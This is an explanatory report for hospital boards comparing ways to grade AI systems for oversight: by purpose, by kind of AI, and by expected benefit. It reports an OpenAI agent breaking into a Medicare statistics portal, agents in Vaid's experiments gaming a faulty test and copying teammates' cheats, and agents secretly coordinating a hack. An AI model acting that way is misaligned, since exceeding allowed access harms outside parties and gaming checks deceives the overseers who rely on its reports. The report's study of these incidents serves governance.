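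### How agencies have applied the test

The latest government-wide inventory, which OMB published in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses of AI in 2025. Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). News reports put the growth since 2024 at either 105%, based on a count of 1,757 uses for 2024, or about 70%, based on the 2,133 that FedScoop found in an updated version of the 2024 list.

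Agencies labelled 445 uses high-impact, or 12.3% of the total, and the VA accounted for 215 of them. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies placed another 110 in a category presumed to be high-impact but decided that they did not meet the definition. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 447 uses, more than any other agency, yet labelled very few of them high-impact. That may be correct, since a health department does plenty of office work, but the nature of the work alone does not easily explain the contrast with the VA.

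The wording of the test appears to affect which uses agencies label high-impact. Before M-25-21, agencies had to flag AI that would "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting people's rights or safety. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged under the older test, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it. Agencies justified more than half of the 32 changes by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. The 32 include software that helps FBI field offices triage threats, which surely influences what agents investigate first.

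Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report, told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy, would prefer to ask whether the AI is part of the decision process at all, because that is much easier to determine. Friedler's test would cover more of the trivial uses, but a board could probably accept that, since having to reduce a system's oversight later is a smaller problem than discovering too late that nobody was watching it.

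An organization can label a use correctly and still not do the work the label requires. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about how the agency was controlling the risk. Agencies had until early April 2026 to put the seven practices in place or stop using the AI, and around that date some removed the high-impact label from uses in their inventories. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that in September the Small Business Administration's inspector general called for better classification of the agency's high-impact uses. When a label requires extra work, the people who would have to do that work should not be the only ones who decide whether to apply the label.

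### The three hospital systems under both sets of rules

Suppose that the imaginary hospital is in the EU, and then that it is an American hospital run by the VA.

| System | EU's AI Act | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Note tool | Not high-risk; the supplier probably has to mark the text as AI-generated | Possibly high-impact |
| Sepsis model | High-risk, as a medical device | Presumed high-impact, but the hospital can argue otherwise |
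| Purchasing agent | Not high-risk | Probably not high-impact |

The two regimes disagree most clearly about the note tool. Drafting visit notes is not a listed use in the EU, and a tool that only records and summarises is unlikely to be a medical device, though it would probably become one if the supplier added a feature that suggested diagnoses. Under the American test, the answer depends on whether doctors check the drafts. The next doctor to see the patient will rely on the note, so if the first one signs it without reading it, the AI's text becomes a basis for treatment. The VA labels its summaries of clinical data high-impact, which suggests that it would seriously consider the same label for the note tool.

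Both regimes start by treating the sepsis model as dangerous. In the EU, software that helps to diagnose patients generally needs an outside assessment as a medical device, which makes it high-risk, and a nurse's check does not change that. The American hospital could argue that the alert only prompts a nurse to look, and that the nurse's examination is the real basis for treatment. This argument works for patients who trigger an alert but is much weaker for those whose sepsis the model misses, because no alert sounds and the nurse may have no other reason to look. Vought includes among the risks of AI a system that "silently declines to take an action", which describes a missed alert. The hospital should therefore keep the high-impact label.

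The purchasing agent is not on the EU's list or a component of a regulated product. In the United States, buying gloves is not among the categories presumed to be high-impact, and for now a human buyer confirms each order. If the hospital removed that check, the agent's output would become the only basis for each purchase. The agent would then be high-impact if running out of routine medicines significantly affects patients' health, which the memorandum leaves to the agency to judge.

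### General-purpose tools

A general-purpose chatbot has no single use for a board to grade. More than three-quarters of the largest federal agencies have given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees, according to an OMB official quoted by FedScoop. Those employees may be polishing emails or summarising medical files, and a board can't tell which from the product's name.

The best reply is that an organisation should list uses as well as products. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify ordinary uses of off-the-shelf software on a single form, but requires them to report every high-impact use individually. The hospital could do likewise, with one entry for office work on its chatbot and a separate entry for any use that affects patients. This keeps the list short, but it works only if somebody reports the serious uses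 to the person who maintains it.

The AI Act makes whoever changes an AI system's purpose responsible for the new use. (It also has separate rules for the makers of general-purpose models.) If the hospital used its office chatbot to rank emergency patients, it would take on a provider's duties once the high-risk rules apply. The original supplier would have to help with documents, known faults and technical access. But the European Union's 2026 amendment releases a supplier from this duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in a contract could therefore leave the hospital to meet a provider's duties without the supplier's help.

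### Use beyond the stated purpose

Staff often start using software for new tasks. A doctor might ask the note tool which antibiotic to prescribe. A ward manager might use the sepsis scores to choose who gets the last intensive-care bed, although the supplier tested the model for raising alerts, not for comparing patients who are already very ill. The tools' inventory entries would still read "drafts visit notes" and "warns of sepsis".

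The supplier also writes the stated purpose, so it can describe its product narrowly to avoid a stricter tier while knowing that customers will use it in other ways. European legislators faced this problem when they banned AI that makes intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose. It also covers systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards, whatever purpose the provider states.

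Both regimes partly cover changes of use. Vought lists inappropriate repurposing among the causes of AI risk, counts a significant change of purpose or setting as a modification of the system, and requires monitoring that can detect changes in how an agency uses it. A board could similarly grade a system by what people do with it, regardless of how the supplier describes it. The trustees could require a report on any new clinical use, and once a year have somebody outside the project compare the inventory with the system's logs and with what staff say they use it for. These checks would miss an employee who uses a personal chatbot account on a phone, but they would catch the ward manager, whose kind of quiet change to an approved system could do a lot of harm in a hospital.

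### How bad and how likely

A system's purpose gives a board a fair idea of how bad a failure could be, but not of how likely one is. Suppose one sepsis model misses 10 of every 100 cases and another misses 40. They have the same purpose, users and setting, so a rule based only on use gives them the same grade. The board would spend as much time on the good model as on the poor one, and might feel equally reassured about both.

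Supporters can answer that a board needs a starting level of oversight before it has reliable evidence of failure rates, and that purpose should determine how much evidence management must produce. A triage tool would need test results from the hospital's own patients before launch, while an advertising tool might need none. Once results arrive, the board can watch the poor model more closely or refuse to use it. This is a good answer, but supporters who give it concede that a board cannot use purpose alone to decide how closely to watch a system throughout its use.

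The answer is less convincing for the purchasing agent. Ordering supplies sounds harmless, so both regimes would rank the agent near the bottom and require little or no evidence about it. But once the human buyer stops confirming orders, the agent will act on its own mistakes, while a forecasting tool with the same purpose can only make recommendations.

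## The view that the kind of AI should decide

Two systems with the same purpose, such as the forecasting tool and the purchasing agent, can fail in different ways. Supporters of grading by kind argue that a board can learn things from the kind of AI that it can't learn from the purpose, especially how likely a failure is and whether anyone can undo it. Regulators sometimes treat kinds of AI differently too. For example, US guidance to banks on models excludes generative and agentic AI.

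### How the technology changes the way a system fails

The sepsis model takes a fixed set of measurements and returns one number. The hospital can run it on the records of several thousand past patients, compare its scores with what happened to them, and count the cases it missed. The note tool takes in whatever a doctor and patient say, including slang, interruptions and a relative answering for the patient. A test can cover only a tiny part of that range, so good results are weaker evidence of future performance than they are for the sepsis model.

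The note tool's output can also vary when its input stays the same. A typical predictive model always gives the same score for the same data, but a generative model usually generates text partly at random, so the same consultation can produce an accurate note on one run and a note with an invented allergy on the next. Notes are also harder to check than scores. Software can compare ten thousand sepsis scores with patients' diagnoses in seconds, but judging whether a note left out something important usually requires going back to the recording.

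After an accident, the hospital needs to know why the system failed and whether it will fail that way again. If the sepsis model is simple, an analyst can show how much each laboratory result added to a patient's score. Nobody can yet do that reliably for a large language model, and the reasons it gives for an answer may not be what produced the answer. But many predictive models, such as those that read scans, are also hard to explain, so the kind of AI is only a rough guide to whether a system's failures can be explained.

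An AI system's power to act probably matters most to a board. When a system only gives advice, its mistakes do no harm until a person acts on them, and that person may catch them first. An agent can act without this check. The danger then depends on whether anyone can reverse the action. A hospital can often cancel an order for gloves the same day, but it cannot unsend a letter telling four hundred patients that their operations have been moved.

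Suppliers can change a system after the hospital has tested it. A sepsis model that runs on the hospital's own computers stays the same until somebody there replaces it. But the company behind a language model may update it without the hospital, or even the note tool's supplier, noticing.

Many systems can also run on one model. If the note tool, the office chatbot and the purchasing agent all use the same company's language model, one bad update could impair all three at once, even though the inventory lists them as separate systems with different purposes and owners. A board that graded each system by its purpose would miss this. Adding a column to the inventory for the underlying model would take little work, and the trustees could then ask what the hospital would do if that model failed for a day.

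### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has described in some detail which properties make an agent risky. The country's digital ministry (MDDI) announced the first version of IMDA's guidance at Davos in January (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Version 1.5 followed in May, after comments from more than 60 companies (IMDA, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

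IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions its tools and permissions allow. Autonomy is how far the agent can decide for itself how to reach a goal. The purchasing agent has a small action-space, since it can only check stock and place orders, but it would have a good deal of autonomy if nobody confirmed the orders. Management could shrink the action-space by blocking orders above a set amount, or reduce the autonomy by making the agent follow a fixed procedure for choosing a supplier.

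IMDA assesses a proposed use by how bad a failure would be (impact) and how likely one is (likelihood). The last column of this table applies IMDA's factors to the hospital's purchasing agent, assuming no human buyer is involved.

| Factor | What raises the risk | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Impact** | | |
| Domain and use | Little tolerance for error | Low for gloves, higher for medicines |
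| Sensitive data | Access to personal or confidential data, especially if the agent stores it | Prices and contracts, but no patient records |
| Access to outside systems | The agent could leak data to them or disrupt them | Sends orders to suppliers |
| Scope of actions | It can change data as well as read it, or has many tools | Can place orders, but little else |
| Reversibility | Actions are hard to undo, such as signing a contract | Some orders will bind the hospital |
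| **Likelihood** | | |
| Autonomy | It chooses its own steps | Chooses the supplier and the quantity |
| Task complexity | Many steps, or difficult judgments | Modest |
| Exposure to outside systems | It reads untrusted data, which may contain hidden instructions | Reads suppliers' catalogues |
| Outside provider | The organisation cannot see or control much of the agent | Depends on who built it |
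| System complexity | Several agents interact | A single agent |

IMDA lists the use first, so even in guidance written specifically for agents, the kind of AI does not by itself determine how much oversight a system should get. IMDA also doesn't weight the factors, so a board would have to work out whether an agent that makes small irreversible purchases deserves more attention than one that reads patients' records but cannot change them.

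One of IMDA's case studies uses fewer factors. Dayos, a Singapore software company, wanted an agent to handle its internal IT requests. It first scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, fell into the lowest tier, where the agent acts without an engineer and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For the next 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault but an engineer must approve the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos graded an agent's actions rather than whole systems. No board has time to do that, but it could approve the three questions and leave the scoring to management.

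The drug company MSD grades AI agents on five levels by how much they can do without a person, and only agents at the higher levels must go through its most demanding technical review. By default, MSD also confines agents built into purchased software to that software, because suppliers may not have tested their agents on other systems.

IMDA lists board members among the leaders who decide what an organisation will use agents for, what data the agents may see and how staff should escalate problems. It does not suggest that directors approve each agent. It recommends human approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions, but warns that continuous approval requests can tire people and lead them to trust the agent too much. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is similarly concerned that institutions in general assume oversight at human speed is enough.

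IMDA therefore suggests monitoring how often reviewers overrule an agent and how long they take to respond. If the hospital's buyer approved 300 orders a day, spent four seconds on each and had never rejected one, the trustees should stop counting the buyer as a safeguard. A spending limit in the purchasing software would be more dependable, since it works even when nobody is checking the orders. IMDA prefers limits like this to written instructions, which an agent may not follow.

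### What agents have done

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that the government tabled in parliament. The agent had been given the task of researching medical spending, and it first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the Australian authorities that the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

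Research on medical spending would rank near the bottom of most lists of dangerous uses, so the breach strongly supports looking at what a system can do as well as what it is for. A chatbot with the same task and no tools could only have given a bad answer. However, this was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so it is weaker evidence about the agents a hospital can buy. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Both that article and ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) report that the government now plans a dedicated AI safety regulator.

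OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, but the company did not email the agency responsible for Medicare until 10 September. The agency's staff saw the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. A rule that serious incidents go straight to the board does not help until someone in the company notices the incident. An inventory would not have helped the Australian agency either, because the agent belonged to someone else.

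Agents can also learn bad habits from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions prohibited agents from tampering with the tests or writing code to suit particular test inputs, and required them to stop and explain if they could not finish the task as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to make the faulty test pass.

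When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code, and software marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats reduced cheating, but not enough. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats in the record still cheated.

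The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one persistent cheater in each network. On one problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but when honest agents issued warnings, it reached only 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% of the time for other agents. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spread depended heavily on the task.

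These results come entirely from programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Still, they are a good reason not to approve agents only one at a time. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson similarly concludes from real events that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group. In one of those events, OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company.

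IMDA warns of this too, yet it advises users of one popular agent platform to use several agents with narrow roles instead of a single all-powerful one. That limits the damage any one agent can do but creates more of the interactions that Vaid studied. If management follows this advice, the board should ask which agents can read each other's work, and who checks that work before other agents see it.

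### Large differences within each kind

Vaid's experiments also contain some of the best evidence against grading by kind. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never cheated. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44% to 96% for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-luna, and from 17% to 58% for another, GPT-5.6-terra. All three were agents with the same tools and rules, so a board that graded by kind would give them the same grade despite large differences in how often they cheated.

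Small changes in the set-up also affected how often agents cheated. When Vaid told lone agents that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen others do so. Among agents that had an empty team record and were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated. Both groups used the same model, so a board could not have predicted the difference from the kind of AI alone, or even from the exact model.

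Language models also differ in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it did not know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's October results, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. If a patient mumbles a drug dose, a note tool that leaves a blank is much safer than one that fills in a plausible number, but a rule based on the kind of AI would give both the same grade.

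The guessing rate excludes the questions that a model gets right, so it is not an overall error rate. A model that cannot answer 10 questions out of 100 and guesses on 59% of them gives about six wrong answers, while one that cannot answer 80 and guesses on 11% of them gives about nine. The firm also ran the models at different effort settings.

Keeping a list of trustworthy models would not solve the board's problem either. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most honest model in Vaid's experiments but guessed on half of the questions it could not answer. Vaid also cites other researchers' finding that an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates far more often than an OpenAI model did.

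Supporters of grading by kind could reply that a board can use the kind of AI to decide which evidence to ask for, even though it cannot use it to predict the results. The board would ask how many cases a predictive model misses, how often a generative model produces made-up information, and what an agent can do before a person has to approve it. This is a sensible use of the factor, but the board would then be basing the level of oversight on the answers rather than on the kind of AI.

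### Rules based on what a model can do

Another way to avoid broad categories is to grade each model by its capabilities. The EU's AI Act does this for the most powerful general-purpose models, alongside its tiers for particular uses. It presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, since models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable. The provider of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

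Providers can show they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). A safety framework is a developer's written policy for preventing catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to publish their frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law also covers models that a company uses only internally, which is how OpenAI was using the agent that broke into the Medicare portal.

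*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets out how such a policy should work. The developer first states how much risk is tolerable, for example no more than a 10% chance a year that its model helps someone to damage critical infrastructure. It then chooses a measure of danger, such as the model's score on hacking tasks, and a measure of safety, such as the share of harmful requests that its safeguards block. The tolerable risk and the hacking score together determine the minimum share that the safeguards must block. If the developer cannot reach that minimum, it should pause. Such a rule is attractive to a board because the directors can agree it in advance, when no product launch is waiting for their decision.

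Campos and colleagues also want a named owner for each risk, oversight by the board and an independent audit. Few developers promise all of this. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The researchers did this work at SaferAI, which also produced the proposal behind their criteria, so a low score partly means that a developer disagrees with SaferAI. They also scored only written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has published.

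According to the assessment, three developers had a board-level committee overseeing these risks, though Anthropic's inclusion is doubtful. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can demand reports and review management's decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. At Naver, a South Korean internet company, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. Anthropic's board approves the company's safety policy and receives reports on capabilities and safeguards, but it had no designated risk committee. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that sees the reports before the company releases a model. OpenAI and Naver scored 90% on this criterion, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine developers scored 10% or less. A hospital that takes its sepsis model to a quality committee therefore has a clearer route to its directors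 than most of these frameworks describe.

Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic has since issued a third version of its policy, which no longer promises to pause regardless of whether competitors do, although the company explained its reasons at length. In August 2025 xAI changed "would" to "may" in several of its commitments without giving a clear justification. If a board relies on a threshold to decide when to step in, management should not be able to weaken it without the board's consent.

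It is also becoming harder to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Most of Anthropic's tests of whether a model could work autonomously had become too easy to be informative, and its evidence included a survey of its own staff.

In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for progress accelerated by AI. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on observations of current models. The policy allows either basis. Acting on a forecast gives directors more time to demand safeguards, but they cannot check a forecast the way they could check a test result. They could at least ask an outside evaluator to review it and ask management what evidence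 would change its mind.

A hospital's trustees cannot run such tests themselves. They can ask which model a product uses and whether its developer has published a safety framework, but the answers will not help them much with the note tool. Developers set these thresholds to prevent catastrophes, and a model well below all of them can still put a false allergy in a patient's note.

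## The view that expected benefit should count

A system's purpose and the kind of AI it uses help directors judge what could go wrong, but they don't explain why the hospital wants it. Some directors therefore want the expected benefit to affect how the board treats a system. They may mean that a large benefit justifies more risk, or that it calls for more of the board's attention.

### Accepting more risk and paying more attention

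A board weighs a system's benefit against its risk when deciding whether to approve it. A hospital might accept many false alarms from a model that saved thirty lives a year, but not from one that saved a little paperwork. The oversight level is a separate decision about how much attention the board pays to the system, and expected benefit can matter there too. If the hospital has cut its budget for typists because it expects the note tool to replace them, the trustees need to know whether the tool saves that much work.

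Directors who confuse the two may make the serious mistake of concluding that a very promising system needs less oversight. A hospital that accepts extra risk for a large benefit has more reason to keep watching the system.

| Expected benefit | Risk | Should the hospital go ahead? | How closely should the board watch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | High | Only with good evidence that the benefit outweighs the risk | Closely, both for harm and for missing benefit |
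| Large | Low | Yes | Fairly closely, mainly to see whether the benefit arrives |
| Small | High | No | Enough to confirm that nobody uses it anyway |
| Small | Low | Management can decide | An inventory entry is enough |

The main reason to watch a safe but promising system is that people rarely report a benefit that fails to appear. An injured patient complains, and the hospital investigates. But if the note tool saves each doctor three minutes a day instead of the expected thirty, nobody files an incident report, and the hospital may keep paying for it for years.

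Strategy is also the board's own work. For *Navigating uncertainty* (2025), the consulting firm Deloitte interviewed nine directors who together sit on more than 25 boards. One director could imagine a subcommittee working to reduce AI risks but thought the entire board should keep handling AI strategy. Deloitte also advises boards to check whether the company's spending matches its priorities.

But a board that set oversight by expected benefit alone could miss a small tool that hurts people, as could a board briefed only on core projects. A large expected benefit is a reason to raise a system's oversight level, but a small one is not a reason to lower it.

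### How the FDA weighs benefit against risk

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) largely separates the question of how much review a medical device needs from the question of whether to allow its sale. A device's class, which depends mainly on its risk, determines how much review it needs before sale. Benefit matters most when reviewers decide whether the device can be sold.

| Class | Risk | Example | What the maker usually has to do |
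|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low | Tongue depressor | Follow general controls, such as rules on labelling, quality and reporting injuries; most need no review before sale |
| II | Moderate | Infusion pump | Follow general controls and special controls for that type of device, such as particular tests; show that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, a route called 510(k) |
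| III | High | Pacemaker | Get premarket approval, with scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective |

A new kind of device has no equivalent on the market, so it falls into Class III by default. If its risk is low or moderate, the maker can ask the FDA to put it in Class I or II through the De Novo route. A sepsis model that the FDA regulated as a device would probably be in Class II.

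For premarket approval, the law requires the FDA to weigh "any probable benefit to health" against "any probable risk of injury or illness". The FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019) explains how reviewers do this, both for premarket approval and for De Novo requests. They consider what kind of benefit the device offers, how large it is, how likely a patient is to get it and how long it lasts. They also consider how severe, likely and lasting the harms are, including the consequences of false alarms and missed cases if the device is diagnostic. Finally, they take account of the other treatments available, the risks patients would accept and the uncertainty of the evidence. The FDA does not combine these factors into a score, so two careful reviewers could disagree.

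One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an implant for patients with a severe chronic illness whom no other treatment has helped. It gives a patient a 75% chance of substantial benefit, but the surgery carries a 1% chance of death, and the trial lasted only a year. The FDA would probably approve it, because most patients say they would take the risk and have few if any alternatives, but it could limit the surgery to specially trained surgeons. A 1% chance of death would be unacceptable for a device that treated mild headaches.

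A "probable" benefit generally needs valid scientific evidence, and unsubstantiated opinions do not count. Trustees could borrow this rule, since a supplier's forecast is at first only an opinion. They could also copy how the FDA handles uncertainty. It may accept more uncertainty about a new technology that meets an unmet need, which allows earlier approval, and it can require the maker to collect more data afterwards.

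The National Law Review points out that the guidance does not cover the 510(k) route. Under that route, the maker of a typical Class II device mainly shows that the device resembles an older one, so trustees should not read "FDA-cleared" as proof that a product helps patients.

### A formula for the benefit of a warning model

For a model that raises alerts, statisticians can put benefit and harm on one scale. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, compare the method to working out the profit on wine bought in euros and sold in dollars, which requires an exchange rate. The formula is:

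Net benefit = true positives/n − false positives/n × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients, a true positive is an alert for a patient who has sepsis, and a false positive is an alert for one who does not. The threshold t is the lowest risk of sepsis at which doctors would want somebody to act, for example by examining the patient.

The threshold, t, sets the exchange rate between false alarms and true alerts, which is t/(1 − t). Suppose doctors are only just willing to examine a patient with a 10% risk of sepsis. If they examine ten such patients, on average they will find one case and do nine needless examinations, so finding one case must be worth nine needless examinations to them. Each false alarm therefore cancels one-ninth (0.1/0.9) of a true alert.

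If the hospital's model monitors 1,000 patients and raises 80 true alerts and 200 false ones, its net benefit with t at 10% is 0.080 − 0.200 × 1/9, or about 0.058. The model is as useful as one that found 58 patients with sepsis and raised no false alarms.

The hospital could also examine nobody, which has a net benefit of zero, or examine everybody. If 100 of the 1,000 patients have sepsis, the same alerts compare with examining everybody like this:

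| Threshold t | Net benefit of following the alerts | Net benefit of examining everybody |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.076 | 0.082 |
| 10% | 0.058 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.030 | −0.125 |
| 30% | −0.006 | −0.286 |

At 2%, doctors worry so much about missing sepsis that they should examine everybody without using the model. At 30%, they object so strongly to needless examinations that the alerts do more harm than good.

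*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives a simple way to find these limits. Following the alerts is better than examining nobody when the share of alerts that are right is above t. Here that share is 80 out of 280, or 29%. Following the alerts is better than examining everybody when the share of patients without an alert who have sepsis is below t. Here that share is 20 out of 720, or 2.8%. The model is therefore worth using for any threshold between 2.8% and 29%. Trustees don't need the formula to follow this, only the two percentages from management and a threshold from the doctors.

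Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary if the threshold t does not reflect the real harms and benefits of acting. The hospital's doctors should agree on a range of thresholds before they see the results, because afterwards anyone who wants the model could choose a range that makes it look better. The right range also depends on the treatment. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (2019), Vickers and the same co-authors explain that a more effective treatment generally lowers the threshold, since finding a case does more good.

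*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 performance measures and recommends that researchers always include a measure of clinical usefulness, such as net benefit. But the net benefit formula leaves out the price of the software unless someone adds it. It also assumes that staff act on the model's alerts, which bring no benefit if nurses have learned to ignore them.

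### A benefit that a trial confirmed

The best evidence of benefit comes from comparing people who use the AI with similar people who don't. Swedish researchers did this for breast cancer screening by randomly assigning 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or the normal process, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. The software determined whether one or two radiologists should read each woman's images and helped them spot suspicious areas.

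Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. The rate of false alarms did not rise, as 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared in both groups. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, summarizes the trial's earlier results, in which radiologists' reading work fell by 44% and the number of cancers found rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women.

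The researchers mainly wanted to know whether more women in the AI group would develop cancers between screenings, which could mean that the screening had missed them. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the researchers could rule out a rate more than 20% higher with AI, the limit they had set in advance.

A hospital board could approve a similar system with some confidence, but it would not know whether the system saves lives, because the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. The trial also did not measure overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble, and it tested only one product in one country's screening programme. Other research suggests that such gains can carry over to new places. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer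 screening* (2026) compared a system with radiologists across five screening services, and the system maintained its performance in all five. Overall, it found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first radiologist to read the images, but it would have recalled 6.5% of women for more tests instead of 5.5%.

### A benefit that did not transfer

In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes software for patients' records, released a model to predict sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before independent researchers had tested it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

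*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It raised alerts for 6,971 patients, of whom only about 12% had sepsis.

On these figures, 843 alerts were right and 6,128 were wrong. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit is about 0.004, equivalent to finding four cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. The model is better than both examining everybody and examining nobody only if the hospital's threshold is between about 5.4% and 12.1%. Even these results overstate its benefit, because only 183 of the patients it caught had not already received timely antibiotics.

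Epic's forecast was too high partly because of how it had defined sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, who said that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated each one from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that staff had already recognised. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, only that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. A board could easily miss this, because the supplier's figure was accurate but measured something other than what the hospital needed to know.

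Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The new version did better than the first at all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. This time Epic's own estimate, 0.83 to 0.86, was about right. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

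The benefit of the second version varies widely between hospitals. At MetroHealth in Cleveland the AUC was 0.92, the highest of the four. But with a threshold of 10% and a cut-off that catches 60% of cases, the net benefit there is only about 6 cases per 1,000 patients, compared with about 26 at Oregon Health & Science University, where the AUC was lower, at 0.85. The main reason is that sepsis was more than three times as common among the patients in Oregon. A hospital therefore can't take its expected benefit from another hospital's results, and Wong, Currey and colleagues advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients. They did not study whether the new version reduces deaths.

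### Optimistic forecasts

People who propose an AI system usually also forecast its benefit, and they have an incentive to be optimistic. If the board accepts more risk when the forecast benefit is large, managers and suppliers can get approval by exaggerating it.

If a forecast benefit is large but has no evidence behind it, the board should count it when setting the level of oversight but not when deciding whether to approve the project. Managers who exaggerate would then face more questions instead of getting easier approval. Some might respond by understating the benefit, but that would make the project harder to fund, which limits the temptation.

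The board can also make forecasts testable. Before the hospital buys the note tool for every clinic, management could write down how many minutes it expects the tool to save each doctor, how it will measure the savings and when it will report back. The trustees could release the money in stages and compare past forecasts with results to learn whose estimates they can trust.

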